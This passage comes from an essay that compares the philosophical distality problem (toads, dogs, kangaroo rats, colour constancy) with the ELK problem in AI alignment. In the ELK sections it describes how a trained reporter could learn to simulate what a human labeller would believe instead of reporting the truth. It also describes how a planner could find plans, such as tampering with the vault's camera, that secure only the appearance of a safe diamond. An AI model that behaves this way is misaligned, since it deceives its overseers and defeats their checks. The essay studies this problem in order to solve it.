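| T4 | Pr(B given X) is higher than Pr(B) | No | Yes |
| T5 | Pr(X given B) is higher than for any rival to X | Yes | No |
| T6 | Pr(B given X) is higher than for any rival to X | No | Yes |
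| T7 | Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) is higher than for any rival to X | No | Yes |
| T8 | Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) is higher than for any rival to X | No | Yes |

No theory passes both tests, and only T5 passes the distality test.

Some of the eight theories are equivalent. T3 and T4 are equivalent because X makes B more likely exactly when B makes X more likely, and Roche and Sober count them as one. T6 and T8 always rank the candidates in the same order, because T8 subtracts the same number, Pr(B), from every candidate's T6 score. Roche and Sober treat these two as different, but this does not affect their result.

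None of the basic theories passes both tests on its own, and neither does any of the 240 hybrids that Roche and Sober build from them. With seven basic theories, there are 120 ways to choose two or more. For each selection, they join the theories' conditions with "and" to make one hybrid and with "or" to make another.

The "and" hybrids fail because X must meet every condition. Any hybrid that includes T2, T6, T7 or T8 rules out X in the distality test, and any that includes T5 rules out X in the disjunction test. The only remaining combination is T1 with T3/T4, and T1 rules out X in the disjunction test.

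The "or" hybrids fail for the opposite reason, because a rival content needs to meet only one of the conditions. If a hybrid includes T3/T4, T6, T7 or T8, the retinal pattern counts as a content of b. If it includes T5, the disjunction counts as one. The only remaining hybrid, T1 or T2, never gives X as a content of b without also giving Cp.

### Why the proximal cause scores higher

Most of the failures on distality come from a single inequality: the belief is less probable given the dog than given the retinal pattern. To derive it, divide the occasions on which there is a dog into those with the retinal pattern and those without:

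Pr(B | X) = Pr(Cp | X) × Pr(B | Cp & X) + Pr(not-Cp | X) × Pr(B | not-Cp & X)

Because Cp screens off X from B, we can drop X wherever it appears alongside Cp or not-Cp:

Pr(B | X) = Pr(Cp | X) × Pr(B | Cp) + Pr(not-Cp | X) × Pr(B | not-Cp)

So Pr(B | X) is an average of Pr(B | Cp) and Pr(B | not-Cp), weighted by the chances that a dog does and does not produce the pattern. Pr(B | not-Cp) is lower, since the pattern makes the belief more likely. Pr(B | X) must therefore be lower than Pr(B | Cp), unless dogs always produce the pattern. The screening-off assumption excludes that exception, because it uses the probability of B when there is a dog but no pattern, which is defined only if a dog can fail to produce the pattern.

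Suppose that a dog produces the pattern with probability 0.95, that the belief follows the pattern with probability 0.99, and that it arises without the pattern with probability 0.01. Then

Pr(B | X) = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

while Pr(B | Cp) = 0.99. If better eyesight raised 0.95 to 0.999, Pr(B | X) would rise to about 0.989, which is still below 0.99. Better perception narrows the gap but never closes it.

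T6 and T8 therefore give the retinal pattern as the content. T2 cannot give X as the content, because Pr(B | X) is always less than 1. T3 and T4 allow every link in the chain as content. T1 and T7 also fail, but they need separate proofs because they use the probability of the cause given the belief.

The derivation assumes that the dog can affect the belief only through Cp. If its bark could also produce the belief, the retinal pattern would no longer screen off the dog. Fred Dretske, and later Schulte, built their solutions on cases in which one object can produce the same state through different stimuli.

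### How T5 escapes, and what it costs

T5 selects the candidate that is most probable given the belief, so its choice also depends on how common each candidate is. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability of the belief is about 0.993 given the retinal pattern (Cp) and only about 0.636 given a dog (X). But the pattern never occurs without a dog, while dogs are often present without the pattern. A dog is therefore present whenever the belief and the pattern occur together, and sometimes when the belief occurs without the pattern. Given the belief, the probability of a dog is about 0.676, compared with 0.632 for the pattern and 0.637 for the more distal cause, so T5 selects the dog.

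But T5 also favours "dog or fox" over "dog". If 80% of the beliefs occur with dogs and 20% with distant foxes, "dog" scores 0.8 and "dog or fox" scores 1. When two candidate contents exclude each other, their disjunction scores the sum of their scores, so it scores higher than either whenever both sometimes accompany the belief.

T6 has the opposite strength and weakness. Suppose the belief follows 90% of dogs and 30% of distant foxes. Its probability given "dog or fox" is again a weighted average, here of 0.9 and 0.3, so "dog" scores higher than the disjunction. The same averaging makes the retinal pattern score higher than the dog.

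A theory that makes content depend on how common things are can also assign strange contents. Artiga and Sebastián describe a predator that avoids bees and is often fooled by droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. When the state occurs, the chance that the insect is a dronefly is 0.6, so on T5 the state means "dronefly". It would then be a mystery why the predator avoids the insect. Artiga and Sebastián observe that, on such a theory, killing some bees could be enough to change what an animal's state means.

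### Three responses

Roche and Sober consider three ways to rescue purely probabilistic theories.

The first is to weaken the basic theories. Each gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for b to mean X, but one could claim only that it is sufficient or only that it is necessary. If the condition is only sufficient, the theory can never rule out a rival, so it fails both tests. If it is only necessary, the results are the same as in the table.

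The second is to use a different statistic. On the chain above, Pearson's correlation coefficient, the standard measure of correlation, is always stronger between the belief and the retinal pattern than between the belief and the dog. Mutual information, which measures how much learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about another, doesn't favour the dog either. If the dog influences the belief only through the retinal pattern, then by a theorem called the data processing inequality, the dog cannot carry more information about the belief than the pattern does.

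The third response is to keep the idea behind T7, that b means whatever it confirms most strongly, but to measure confirmation differently. T7 uses the difference Pr(X | B) − Pr(X). Roche and Sober show that their proof against it covers many other measures, but not all of them. One exception squares both terms:

score(X) = Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)²

With this score, the theory passes both tests. In the distality example, the dog scores 0.393, the retinal pattern 0.377 and the more distal cause 0.277. This shows that Roche and Sober's result does not extend to every purely probabilistic theory, which is why they see some promise in the third response and none in the other two.

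They do not think that the squared score is the right account of content. Nobody has given a reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them, and the theory fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction test. The original version allows Y to make the belief less likely than it would otherwise be. In the example with which several theories pass, the probability of the belief is about 0.45 overall but only about 0.15 given Y. That is an odd way to model a fox that people mistake for a dog. The harder version requires X and Y each to make the belief more likely. In that case,

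score(X or Y) = score(X) + score(Y) + 2[Pr(X | B) × Pr(Y | B) − Pr(X) × Pr(Y)]

and all three parts of the sum are positive, so the disjunction always scores higher than X.

Roche and Sober still recommend persistence. They compare their subject to the programme in biology that explains traits by natural selection, where failing so far to explain a particular trait is no reason to abandon the programme. Artiga and Sebastián are more pessimistic. They argue that if mental states depend most strongly on their proximal causes but usually have distal contents, it is unclear what statistical dependence contributes to a theory of content. They suggest looking to functions instead. But selection gives the toad's detector the function of responding to retinal impressions as well as to worms, so a theory based on functions also needs a further condition to make the worm the content.

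## How far the two problems are the same

Training shapes a reporter much as selection shaped the toad, and it leaves a similar doubt. Selection could favour a response to worms only by favouring a response to the impressions that worms make on the retina. Training can favour true answers only by favouring answers that match the labels. It is tempting to conclude that ELK is the distality problem in a new setting. Christiano and colleagues supply most of the material for an argument to that effect, but they do not lay it out in steps, so the premises below are a reconstruction:

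1. The labeller's judgement determines the label.
2. Given the label, the truth makes no further difference to the loss.
3. In each training case, either the labeller's belief is true or the label follows her belief instead of the truth.
4. What a reporter's answers are about depends only on what training responded to.

If all four are true, nothing in training makes the reporter's answers about the diamond rather than about what a person would believe.

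### From the truth to the loss

The labeller's judgement almost always determines the label, and the exceptions are accidents. Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, raises the problem for an AI system's goals. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. One day she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither the strawberries nor her beliefs explain that label, so a model would have to take account of the banana peel to predict it. Such accidents give a model no more reason to track the truth than to track the labeller's beliefs, and they add one more thing it might learn to track, the pressing of the button.

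Developers could also take the labels from an instrument, such as a scale under the pedestal. The scale's reading would then replace the labeller's judgement, but a fake of the right weight would give the same reading as the real object.

The claim that the truth makes no further difference, given the label, needs a correction. The loss depends on both the label and the reporter's output, and the truth can affect either. In the earlier example, a direct translator has no loss on most of the scenes labelled "yes", but a loss of 1 on each of the 20 in which a reflection fooled the labeller. So even among scenes with the same label, the truth affects the translator's loss by changing its output. But once the label and the output are both fixed, the truth never makes a further difference to the loss. This narrower claim is enough for the argument, because the truth's extra influence can only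 raise the translator's loss.

As the same example showed, the translator and the simulator have the same loss on perfect labels, and the simulator has the lower loss when the labels follow false beliefs. To favour the translator, developers would need correct labels for cases where the belief a reporter might simulate is false. Such labels are possible, but a simulator of someone better informed may still fit them.

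So far, the two problems share some mathematics. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Roche and Sober make the comparison, but it takes only a change of letters. Let D mean that the diamond is there, J that the labeller judges it to be there, and Y that the label is "yes". If J screens off D from Y, then

Pr(Y | D) = Pr(J | D) × Pr(Y | J) + Pr(not-J | D) × Pr(Y | not-J)

Suppose the labeller recognises the diamond in 98% of the scenes that contain it, and her hand slips once in a thousand scenes. Then Pr(Y | D) = 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.979, while Pr(Y | J) = 0.999. The label is more probable given her judgement than given the diamond, just as the belief about the dog was more probable given the retinal pattern than given the dog. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra, arguing that a concept of something late in the chain already reflects whatever happened earlier,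 while a concept of something early can't reflect what happens later.

If the labeller never errs and always records the label she intends, both probabilities are 1. Truth and the labeller's belief therefore tie in ELK when the labels are perfect. Roche and Sober's assumptions exclude this case, and in their version of the distality problem the nearer item scores higher than the dog on most measures.

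### What training adds to the labels

The premise that content depends only on what training responded to resembles Artiga's statement of teleosemantics, except that it replaces selection with training and adds the word "only".

That word is too strong if training responds to nothing but labels. The final weights also depend on the starting weights, the form of the calculation and any penalty that developers add. With a penalty, the training program minimises a sum:

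total = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. If the translator and the simulator both have zero loss on the answers, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total, however small λ is. A defender of the premise could count the penalty among the things that training responded to. But the penalty might favour the truth, so it would no longer follow that nothing in training does. Whether the penalty favours the truth depends on the particular penalty and predictor.

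One possible penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose it computes events roughly in the order they happen, and the footage last. A translator that reads off the diamond's location needs only the earlier steps, but a simulator needs the finished footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation that went into the states it reads. They would also count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest. In their example, a robber tampers with the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later a clue appears, perhaps because a fake screen rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether a viewer will ever see a clue.

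They also describe a case in which this penalty favours the wrong reporter. A very competent robber first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can predict with certainty that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but it cannot yet predict whether the diamond will be safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the diamond's safety or the viewer's belief in it would answer "yes" early and incur a smaller penalty. A person's belief about an event can be predictable before the event is, but the toad has no equivalent of this case because its retinal impression always comes after the worm.

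The predictor's structure may also help the simulator directly, since the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of how people think. Developers might try to block this, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could then learn its own model of the labeller, which may still be simpler than a translation. The predictor may hold information about both the diamond and the labeller, so having structure does not by itself favour either reporter.

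A better reason to doubt the premise is that the reporter reads states already shaped by the predictor's training, which used camera recordings and no labeller. To explain what they mean by a model "knowing" something, Christiano and colleagues list some informal signs. One is that a feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and that this correlation causes the model to have a lower loss. Another is that the model's outputs would have had a much higher loss if the facts had been different.

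These signs are close to a function-based theory of content, with low loss taking the place of survival. If a state inside the predictor tracks tampering, and training preserved it because this tracking improved the forecasts, then on such a theory the state is plausibly about tampering. A reporter that read the state could inherit this content even if the labels it was trained on did not favour it.

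But the distality problem now arises for the predictor. Its states lowered the loss by improving forecasts of footage, so the same theory might make them about footage. Christiano and colleagues use their signs to judge counterexamples, not to assign contents. From the signs, one can infer at most that there is no special reason to take the predictor's states to be about the labeller's belief.

### Input chain and feedback chain

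The labeller's belief seems to play the part of the retinal impression, but the two lie on different chains. An input chain consists of the causes that lead to a particular answer. A feedback chain runs from the world through the labeller to the change in the reporter's weights. For the vault, they are roughly as follows:

Input chain: opening footage and proposed actions → predictor's states → reporter's answer

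Feedback chain: diamond → footage → labeller's judgement → label → loss → change in weights

The toad's retinal impression lies on its input chain and helps cause the T5(2) activity. The closest equivalent in the vault is the footage. The labeller's judgement of a scene, by contrast, lies only on the feedback chain. It helps set the weights and so affects answers about later scenes, but it does not cause the answer that the training program compares it with. After training, the reporter may answer questions about scenes that nobody has judged.

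Causal theories of content do not seem to favour the truth over a person's judgement, because the same rule counts against both. On these theories, as Roche and Sober note, a state cannot be about anything that could not cause it, which excludes propositions about the future. This excludes the diamond's future location, since the theft has not happened when the planner considers a plan, and never will if the owner rejects the plan. A causal theory would also seem to exclude the judgement that a person would make if she saw the footage, because that judgement does not cause the reporter's answer.

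In one of Christiano and colleagues' more detailed designs, the input chain changes between training and use. During training, the reporter reads states that the model has inferred from the opening footage and the footage that followed, so the diamond can affect the answer through the camera. When the planner considers a new plan, there is no later footage, so what eventually happens to the diamond can't affect the answer.

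A theory based on covariation could allow forecasts to be about the future. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts two versions of teleosemantics. On Neander's causal version, a state is about worms if it has the function of being caused by worms. On a probabilistic version, it is about worms if it has the function of covarying with them, whether or not they cause it. A forecast can covary with a later event because both depend on the same earlier conditions, as a falling barometer covaries with a coming storm. Collier does not discuss trained reporters, but if the probabilistic version applies to them, it lets a forecast be about the diamond but also readmits the labeller's belief as a candidate for what the answers are about, because a simulator's answers covary more closely with what a person would believe than with the diamond.

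The toad and the reporter also get different feedback. A worm feeds the toad that catches it, and well-fed toads leave more offspring with the same detector. A strip of card does not feed a toad, however much it looks like a worm. So the toad gets some feedback from the worm by a route that does not pass through its eyes. The reporter's case is harder in this respect, because nothing in its training corresponds to the meal. If a fake diamond convinces the labeller, she writes "yes", and a reporter that answered "yes" has no loss.

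### Which reporter, and what its answers mean

Equal loss has a counterpart in the philosophers' debate. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez describes an imaginary creature, Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near. Democritus then grabs the thing and eats it. Most such things are peaches. Martínez shows that the mechanism contributes exactly as much to fitness whether we describe it as indicating peaches or indicating orange round things.

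An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Democritus meets 60 peaches, 20 orange balls and 20 things that are neither orange nor round, and eats only the peaches and the balls. Each peach he eats adds 5 units of fitness, and each ball subtracts 1. As an indicator of orange round things, the mechanism has 80 hits, which add 60 × 5 − 20 × 1 = 280 units. As an indicator of peaches, it has 60 hits, which add 300 units, and 20 false alarms, which subtract 20, so the total is again 280. Reclassifying the balls from hits to false alarms doesn't change the total, because Democritus eats the same things either way.

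The translator and the simulator are two different mechanisms, whereas Martínez compares two descriptions of one mechanism. No new situation could reveal a difference in behaviour between Martínez's two descriptions. In the earlier example, the translator and the simulator fit 1,000 training scenes equally well, then give opposite answers in 10 of the next 100. They also depend on different parts of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues observe that one could alter many details of the predictor's net without changing how it represents the footage, and that the translator would then begin to give gibberish answers while the simulator's stayed consistent.

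In the toad's case there is nothing of this kind to discover, because the toad will behave the same way whichever content its T5(2) activity has.

We can therefore ask two separate questions about a trained reporter: which reporter did training produce, and what do its answers mean? Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left no visible trace:

| Reporter | Answer | If "yes" means that the diamond is there | If "yes" means that a person would believe it is there |
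|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "No" | Correct | Incorrect |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | Incorrect | Correct |

A theory of content selects a column, but the owner needs to know the row. The column may be obvious, because the owner asked in English about the diamond, and "yes" in reply means that the diamond is there. The simulator's answer would then be a false claim about the diamond instead of a true one about someone's belief, but the thief would still have the diamond.

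Knowing which reporter training produced helps to settle what its internal states are about. If a reporter's answers follow what a person would believe whenever that differs from the facts, then on many theories of content that would be evidence that the states behind the answers are about belief. But knowing the correct theory of content does not tell us which reporter we have, so a philosopher's condition on content can help an engineer only if it picks out a feature of the mechanism that training could reward or a test could detect.

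Biologists could ask which of two strains of toad would evolve if both responded alike to worms but only one snapped at card. This question is closer to ELK. If the toads' ancestors had never met card, selection would not have favoured either strain for its response to card, so the outcome would depend on chance mutations and on how a toad's brain develops. The distality problem would still arise for whichever strain evolved.

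### Between the belief and the truth

Training might also produce a reporter whose answers match neither the labeller's actual belief nor the truth. Christiano and colleagues find several such reporters by improving the labels and then looking for a bad reporter that still fits them.

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think to check, so she concludes that all is well. The operator labels this as tampering, so a reporter that simulates her has a higher loss. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideally thorough observer, who checks for all 100. It would match the labels and go wrong only later, when the vault's AI exploits some property of transistors that nobody understands.

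AI assistants might help people to learn about transistors too, and the operator could use the new knowledge to create harder training cases. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people would still fit the training data, but it would fail if the predictor had learned things that people and their assistants had not discovered. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with fewer resources than science needs. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

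People could instead search for the model of the world that predicts best and adopt it as their own. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then it is unclear how anyone could use it to label anything except the footage.

Both problems have many candidates, but the candidates are ordered differently. In the toad's case, the light, the retinal impression and the nerve activity are stages in one causal process running from the worm to the brain cells. In ELK, the candidates are possible people, such as the thorough observer and the best-informed scientist, ordered by how much they know. Many of these people will never exist, so they cause nothing, and a theory that assigns content by choosing among a state's causes cannot choose among them.

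As the simulated person becomes better informed, the simulator's answers approach the translator's. Someone who knew everything relevant that the predictor had worked out would give the translator's answers to simple questions about the diamond. A simulator is therefore dangerous only where the planner can exploit something that the simulated person does not know. The toad's case has no parallel to this, because making a retinal impression sharper does not bring it any closer to being a worm.

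### Whether there must be a fact

Perhaps some states have no single correct content. Bergman (2021) defends this view, which he calls "indeterminacy realism", in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* He compares such states to vague words. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but people can still communicate with it because the uncertainty has limits, and it would be wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald. Bergman contrasts this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which a speaker's past use of a word fits every possible rule for using it in future. If content were indeterminate in that way, nothing would mean anything. The frog's case is more like baldness. Its state might be about flies, food or small dark moving things, but not about BB gun pellets, even though a pellet might set it off.

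Bergman's main argument starts from the fact that philosophers cannot agree on what a correct theory should imply about the frog. Some want content to explain the frog's behaviour, which favours "fly" or "food". Others want content to match what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Each side has identified a real property of the frog's state. Bergman thinks the only question left, which one to call "the content", is verbal, and he would call them all contents.

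This argument does not extend to the distality problem. Martínez calls contents that mention the retina "implausibly proximal", and Bergman concedes in a footnote that everyone in the debate finds such contents implausible. If everyone agrees, there is no disagreement to count as evidence of indeterminacy. He suggests that one might tolerate proximal contents as marginal cases if someone could explain systematically what makes them marginal. But that explanation would have to explain much the same thing as a solution to the distality problem.

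Martínez proposes to construct a single content from the many candidates. Democritus's state would be about a cluster of properties that occur together for a reason, as the colour, shape and food value of a peach do. This is an attractive way to treat the peach, but it seems less suited to the reporter, because a diamond's location and a person's belief are not properties of one kind of thing.

Indeterminacy would also do more harm in the vault than in the pond. Bergman imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard it could still decide what to do, because small, dark, moving things in a pond are often flies. The vault's planner, however, searches for plans that get a "yes". If "yes" is indeterminate between "the diamond is there" and "a person believes the diamond is there", the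 search may well find plans that secure only the belief. Bergman does not discuss such a case, and his comparison with vagueness gives no reason to think the indeterminacy would be harmless there.

Bergman also argues that richer minds avoid the indeterminacy. Suppose a frog has swallowed a BB pellet and learns to ignore a dark speck that follows the pop of a BB gun. If its state were about small dark moving things, the frog would now fail to register one that was there, even though it had become better at finding food. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies, or food, all along. Bergman admits that one could instead say the content changed as the frog learned.

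Human beliefs can arise from many kinds of evidence and guide many kinds of action, and he thinks only one content fits all those uses. A reporter that gives one-word answers from fixed weights may be more like the frog that cannot learn than a person with beliefs.

Logic raises a more radical doubt. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns things to its words. Suppose developers could guarantee that a reporter's answers were true of the predictor's internal states under some interpretation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard (first-order) logic is true under some interpretation. So as long as the labeller does not contradict herself, and the predictor has enough internal states to assign to her words, some assignment will make her answers true. Under that assignment, "diamond" might stand for the states that record eggs in one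 scene and screws in another. The guarantee would be almost useless, because a reporter that simply gave the labeller's answers would satisfy it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used results of this kind to argue that the truth of our sentences cannot by itself settle what our words refer to.

The best reply is that, besides making the labels true, a good interpretation should stay the same from scene to scene and help to explain why the predictor succeeds. An interpretation that assigns eggs to "diamond" fails when a scene contains eggs and no diamond. One that changes with every scene needs a list of changes as long as the data, so a penalty on complexity would count heavily against it. Bergman, following Ruth Millikan, gives a similar reply to Kripke's puzzle: the rule for using a representation must explain its past success, which excludes most rules that merely fit its past use.

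Christiano and colleagues also hope that the right interpretation would stand out. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, with software that turns it into video. Even if people would have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, the match might be obvious once someone had found the parts that corresponded to familiar objects. They are not satisfied with this hope, because they want to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any predictor.

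Such replies may deal with the eggs and screws, but they do not exclude the human simulator. "A person would believe that the diamond is there" is a stable interpretation of "yes". It is true of every training scene labelled "yes", and it explains why the reporter matches its labels. Ruling it out requires knowing whether the reporter reads the predictor's states that represent the diamond or only those that represent the footage.

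## Several independent signs of one object

Roche and Sober's proof that the retinal pattern scores higher than the dog assumes that the dog can affect the belief only through that pattern. But many animals can detect the same object by sight, hearing or smell, and respond the same way each time. In 1986 Fred Dretske proposed that this variety can make an animal's internal state represent the object rather than any one sign of it. His idea is relevant to ELK because developers can also give a labeller several kinds of evidence about the diamond.

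### Sight or sound

Dretske started with creatures that have only one kind of evidence. Some ocean bacteria thrive only where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the oxygen-poor sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their death. We can describe this as misrepresentation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can equally well say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still indicate correctly. Dretske accepted that neither description is the right one, and Garson quotes his verdict that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

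Now take a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either is enough to cause the same inner state, R:

snake → snake-shaped retinal impression → R

snake → rattling in the ear → R

R is not about the retinal impression or the rattle, because each causes R just as well without the other. Suppose 100 snakes set off R in a group of rats, 40 by sight alone, 35 by sound alone and 25 by both. The impression was present in 65 cases, the rattle in 60 and the snake in all 100.

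The second route does not solve the problem for every theory that Roche and Sober tested. If the impression always causes R, a theory on which R means whatever makes R most probable still implies that R means the impression, since a silent snake in deep shade may not cause R at all. Dretske argues that if the function of the rat's detection system is to help it detect snakes, and the rat can do so in several ways, then R can indicate a snake without indicating which sign revealed it.

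One could reply that R is about "impression or rattle", which was also present all 100 times. Dretske's answer was that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat often smells a snake before it sees one, the smell may come to cause R by itself. Suppose 30 of the next 100 snakes set off R by smell alone. "Impression or rattle" then covers only 70 of them. We could add the smell to the list, but the rat could go on to learn other signs, so no finite list stays correct throughout its life, whereas "snake" does.

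On a function-based theory, R's content does not change as the list of stimuli grows. Evolution gave rats a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli their learning recruits, so no particular list is ever the content. Garson reports that Dretske himself spoke as if R had a changing content as well as a fixed one, and thinks this was a slip.

Garson's correction excludes particular lists, but it may allow a more general rival. "Some stimulus that learning has linked to R" also describes what happens at the rat's sense organs, and it remains correct however much the rat learns. It would be strange for a rat to represent this, but we need a further reason to exclude it.

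Dretske's answer also does not cover animals that cannot learn new signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that his answer seems to make misrepresentation impossible for innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, which left him without an account of how innate systems come to represent distal things.

### The same object near and far

Schulte's solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which let a perceptual system track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation varies. It needs neither learning nor a second sense. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows quickly. Toads have something similar. In an example Balthazar quotes, an elongated object 1 cm high sets off a toad's T5(2) cells both when it is far away, with an image 2 degrees high, and when it is very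 close, with an image 32 degrees high.

So no single type of retinal pattern is present in all the normal cases, which are those like the past cases that led selection to favour the toad's visual system. The object is present in all of them, and Schulte therefore concludes that the system's function is to respond to the object, not to any particular pattern.

The patterns could still form a list, such as "a 2-degree image or a 3-degree image or ...". Schulte excludes such lists with a second condition, and adds a third to choose between any candidates that remain:

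1. A constancy mechanism must produce the state.
2. The content is the most natural of the state's normal causes, where "natural" means roughly "not disjunctive".
3. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one, which is the one nearest to the state.

The third condition is meant for cases like an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolved to snap at the insect only when it is red. The toad's state might be about a red speck or about a potassium-rich snack, and neither candidate is disjunctive. Schulte chooses the red speck because it is more immediate. He devised the example as an objection to Neander. She held that perceptual states represent visible surface properties, but her own rule for selecting distal contents would let the toad represent the potassium.

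The order of Schulte's conditions matters. If immediacy came before naturalness, it would select the list of retinal patterns, which is causally closer to the state than any insect is. His preference for immediate causes avoids this result only because he has already excluded the proximal candidates.

The constancy mechanism must also have been used in the past. Balthazar imagines animals whose visual system could cope with many kinds of lighting, but whose ancestors only ever lived under one. For those ancestors, the same distal object always produced the same light at the eye. That light was present in every normal case, so an unused ability to cope with other lighting gives no reason to exclude it as the content. Balthazar calls this a minor complaint, but it matters more for a trained reporter, because developers may hope for behaviour in hard cases that no training example required.

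### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Garson first objects that Schulte restricts Dretske's solution without giving a reason. Both accounts rely on a mechanism that turns many different stimuli into one state. Schulte's constancy mechanism does this within a single sense, whereas Dretske's version also covers an animal that sees or hears the same snake. Garson compares Schulte to someone who hears an argument that knowledge requires true belief and repeats it as an argument that knowledge requires justified true belief. The extra requirement may be right, but it needs its own argument. Schulte could justify the narrower account by answering that he only set out to explain perception. Garson replies that a single account of both kinds of case is better, other things being equal, because it shows what they have in common.

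He also finds the naturalness condition ad hoc. It gives the right result, but Schulte added it because his theory would otherwise give the wrong one. Dretske needed no such rule for animals that learn new signs, because no fixed list of stimuli covers all their cases.

Finally, Garson argues that the potassium example raises only the vertical problem of which property of the insect the toad's state represents, not the distality problem. A solution to the distality problem could leave that question unanswered. He recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's theory.

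Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. Dretske's solution could face problems of both kinds. It applies only to perceptual states that can acquire an open-ended range of triggers, and many may be unable to. And if learning to use a smell gives the rat's system a new function of responding to that smell, then on a theory that derives content from functions, learning would add proximal contents instead of removing them. Garson tries to avoid this by referring to "whatever stimuli" learning recruits, which attributes one general function to the system instead of a growing set of particular ones.

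### What the varying stimuli share

Both solutions assume that no single proximal item is present in all the normal cases. Balthazar argues that colour vision does not fit this assumption. In his example, two surfaces fill the field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface is the amount falling on it multiplied by the proportion it reflects. The eye receives only this product, so A in dim light can send it exactly the same amount as B in bright light.

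A simple visual system could solve this by treating the brightest region as white and judging the others relative to it. Researchers once proposed such a mechanism for human vision. In arbitrary units, it gives these results:

| Lighting | Light on A | Light on B | Reaches the eye from A | Reaches the eye from B | Looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
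| Uneven | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

When the even lighting dims, A still looks white although the light from it has halved, so this is a constancy mechanism. But the light from A is also the brightest in view both before and after the dimming. Being the brightest region is a property of the incoming light, and it accompanies every correct "white" state that the system produces. In uneven light, the "white" state follows the brightest region and not the white surface. There is therefore as much reason to say that the system's function is to respond to the brightest region as to say that it is to respond to white surfaces.

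Schulte's preference for immediate causes would favour the light unless naturalness excludes it. Being the brightest region is not obviously disjunctive. It is relational, since it depends on the other regions, but Balthazar argues that the physical basis of colour is relational too. An electron in a surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present level and a vacant higher one. One could instead say that the state represents the surface's overall disposition to reflect light. But many different physical structures can give a surface the same disposition, so that disposition may be disjunctive.

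Real colour vision is much more complicated than the brightest-is-white rule, but Balthazar expects the objection to survive, because leading models of it also work by extracting some complex feature from the stimulation. More generally, if the brain computes a state from the light at the eye, some feature of the light always corresponds to that state, namely the feature the brain computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a candidate of this sort in discussing why a state means "dog" and not "some complex function of all the diverse causal intermediaries". In most cases the function will be far messier than "brightest region", and a preference for simple contents may exclude it. But the exclusion then depends mostly on that preference, and much less on the variety of stimuli than it first seemed to.

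### Better evidence for the labels

In the vault, a second sensor corresponds to a second sense. Suppose the labeller has a camera, a scale under the pedestal and a device that tests how well the stone conducts heat. In 1,000 training scenes that she labels "yes", she relies on the camera in 500, the scale in 300 and the heat test in 200. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the camera shows a diamond will do badly in training if the camera is sometimes blocked or obviously faked. Dretske's reasoning applies here because the labeller doesn't rely on any one sensor for all her labels.

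But the labeller judged that the diamond was there in all 1,000 scenes. A human simulator can model how she weighs the three instruments as easily as it can model how she watches a video, so it still matches every label. It will give the wrong answer when a plan makes all three instruments give false readings at once, which is why Christiano and colleagues did not rely on extra sensors.

In their other proposals, Christiano and colleagues change who supplies the label or what that person knows. They assume that each scheme works as well as it possibly could, so any remaining failure comes from the idea rather than its execution.

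If the person who operated the vault supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer incurs a loss whenever the operator has fooled that observer. But a reporter that simulates an ideally thorough observer still fits the labels, because an observer could have followed every part of the operator's plan if someone had explained it to her.

Perfect inference within the human model would take an impossible amount of computation, but the reporter only needs to do as well as the predictor. If the reporter misses tampering only when the predictor also misses it, a direct translator gets those scenes wrong too, so no training example favours the translator.

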